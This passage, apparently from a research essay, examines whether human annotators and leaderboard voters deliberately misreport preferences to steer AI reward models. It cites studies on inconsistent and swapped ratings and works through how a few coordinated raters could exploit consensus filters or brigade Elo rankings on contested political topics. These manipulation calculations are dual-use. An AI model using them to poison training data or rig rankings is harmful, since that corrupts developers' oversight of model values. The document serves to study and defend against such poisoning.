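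Public leaderboards are the most promising place to look for deliberate misreporting. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Most visitors have no stake in the ranking, but someone who works for, invests in or strongly supports one company does. Unlike an annotator, that person can see which rival ranks above their favourite. Only the hidden model names protect the ranking from them, and they may recognise a model by its style.

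A single vote barely changes a model's rating. If a model has won 5,000 of its 10,000 comparisons against equally strong opponents, one extra win in place of a loss raises its rating by about 0.07 points on the chess scale that such sites commonly use. But 150 such changes raise it by about 10 points, which can be enough to alter the order of closely ranked models. An organised group therefore has far more to gain than one person acting alone, and an outsider could also pay people to vote. Site owners can look for unusual voting patterns, but they know much less about a visitor than an employer knows about its staff. Voters with a stake in the result are probably a small minority, but their exact share is unknown.

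### Inconsistent answers and unnoticed swaps

Researchers who examine annotators' answers find serious problems, but mostly not strategic misreporting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who contradicted themselves in two public datasets. People scored the answers of AI models in PRISM, and scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100 in PluriHarms. The same person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms.

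One person scored a model's friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest.

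The ratings of the reactor request and "Hello" make it unlikely that a permissive faction was trying to loosen the model's rules. A person with that agenda would support it consistently. She wouldn't give the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in another, and she would have no reason to misreport her opinion of "Hello". The earlier results, taken alone, are consistent with strategic misreporting, because the errors all lean one way and removing a minority of raters changes the verdict.

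Ghafouri and colleagues think many of these annotators had no settled opinion to report. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, they classified 57 percent as reflecting no real preference. In another 32 percent, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot from whatever came to mind. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. On this account, the annotators were sincerely reporting beliefs that didn't last.

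Inattention is a simpler explanation and probably accounts for some of the cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording of the question. But people who pay attention only some of the time could produce both patterns. The link between consistency and strictness may also be partly mechanical, because a person who scores every request between 90 and 100 cannot contradict herself by 15 points.

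For the same reason, filtering out inconsistent annotators could make deliberate misreporting worse. An annotator who has decided to call every criticism of her party harmful will be consistent, so the filter would keep her and remove colleagues who were honestly unsure.

People also usually fail to notice when someone else changes their answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 Prolific workers choose the better of two AI answers and then explain why. In four trials per worker, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Workers did not object in 91 percent of these trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One worker chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

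That second answer contradicted her earlier choice, just as a lie would, but she gained nothing from it, and the experimenter had caused the error. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swap, and some of them may have assumed that the website had a fault. Ordinary annotation software doesn't swap people's answers, so the 91 percent isn't an error rate for real preference data. But the experiment suggests that written justifications, like those NVIDIA collected, are weak evidence of sincerity. If people can write plausible reasons for a choice they never made, someone who deliberately makes a false choice can presumably do so too.

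Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the choices reversed at random. For one model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33 percent. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that would be about 16,000 to 33,000 false labels. If each person made 67 comparisons, like the median annotator in *Cultivating Pluralism*, about 240 to 490 people would have to reverse every choice they made. A few dishonest annotators scattered through a large project therefore can't do much general harm.

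### Why a low estimate could be wrong

The evidence so far suggests that paid annotators seldom try to steer a model. But this conclusion relies heavily on averages over large datasets, and an annotator with an agenda wouldn't spread her effort evenly. Suppose that only 50 of 100,000 comparisons concern one political dispute, and that they split 30 to 20. One false choice makes the split 29 to 21 and reduces the fitted gap from 0.405 to 0.323. That reduction is about 2,000 times the effect of a false choice about answer length. A real reward model also learns from related comparisons, which would dilute the effect on this dispute and spread some of it to similar disputes.

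Political subjects are also where people are most likely to care. In the ultimatum experiments, participants gave up money to teach an AI fairness even when only other people would face that AI, so people don't need a personal reward to try to influence a model. An annotator who thinks a model is biased against her side might regard a slanted answer as a fair correction. If the two answers are nearly equal in quality, she may hardly feel that she is lying. Close calls also affect the reward model most. When Wu reversed the closest 30 percent of choices, this nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30 percent left it largely intact.

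Each rater has more influence when fewer people rate an item. NVIDIA's filter would discard a lone extreme answer if the other four raters agreed. But suppose only three people judge a pair, and two of them honestly give it a 2. If the third gives it a −1, the scores differ by three points and NVIDIA drops the pair. She can therefore remove the comparison from the data, though she can't make the worse answer win. By doing this repeatedly, she could reduce the evidence for one side of a dispute while appearing to have only mild opinions.

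Annotators who coordinate can do more than one acting alone. If three of an item's five raters are allies and all give −3, the filter discards the two honest answers as outliers and records unanimous agreement on the false one. With random assignment in a pool of 6,400 annotators, three of ten allies would almost never be assigned the same item. In a pool of 50 specialists, such as people qualified to judge answers in a less common language, five allies would form a majority on about 0.5 percent of items, and ten allies on about 5 percent.

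Annotators sometimes organise over their working conditions. The Nation (2025) quotes a woman whom GlobalLogic raters had contacted for help, who estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Casilli, in *New Report by AFP*, reproduces a report that GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about discrepancies in pay. These accounts show that some annotators know each other and share grievances, whereas the calculation for a single label assumes that the annotator acts alone. Neither account suggests that annotators falsified ratings.

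Automation could concentrate influence among even fewer annotators. If a company uses 5,000 human comparisons to train an AI judge that then rates a million answers, a slant in the comparisons affects all million ratings. Fewer people would have the chance to misreport, but each would have more reason to do so because their comparisons would influence more ratings.

The low estimate also rests on a lack of reported cases, which is weak evidence when the usual checks can't detect them. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether paid annotators misreport to influence a model. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning annotators either to train a model or only to evaluate one, and telling them which they are doing. With about 10,000 judgements on contested subjects from each group, the developer would have a good chance of detecting a shift of two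 percentage points. At 60 cents each, the judgements would cost $12,000, or somewhat more to allow for each person making several of them. Misreporting by people on opposite sides of a dispute might cancel out, so the developer would also have to ask annotators about their politics beforehand, preferably in a survey that seemed unrelated. Even then, the experiment would measure what ordinary recruits do, and would probably miss a small group that had joined the project to influence the model.
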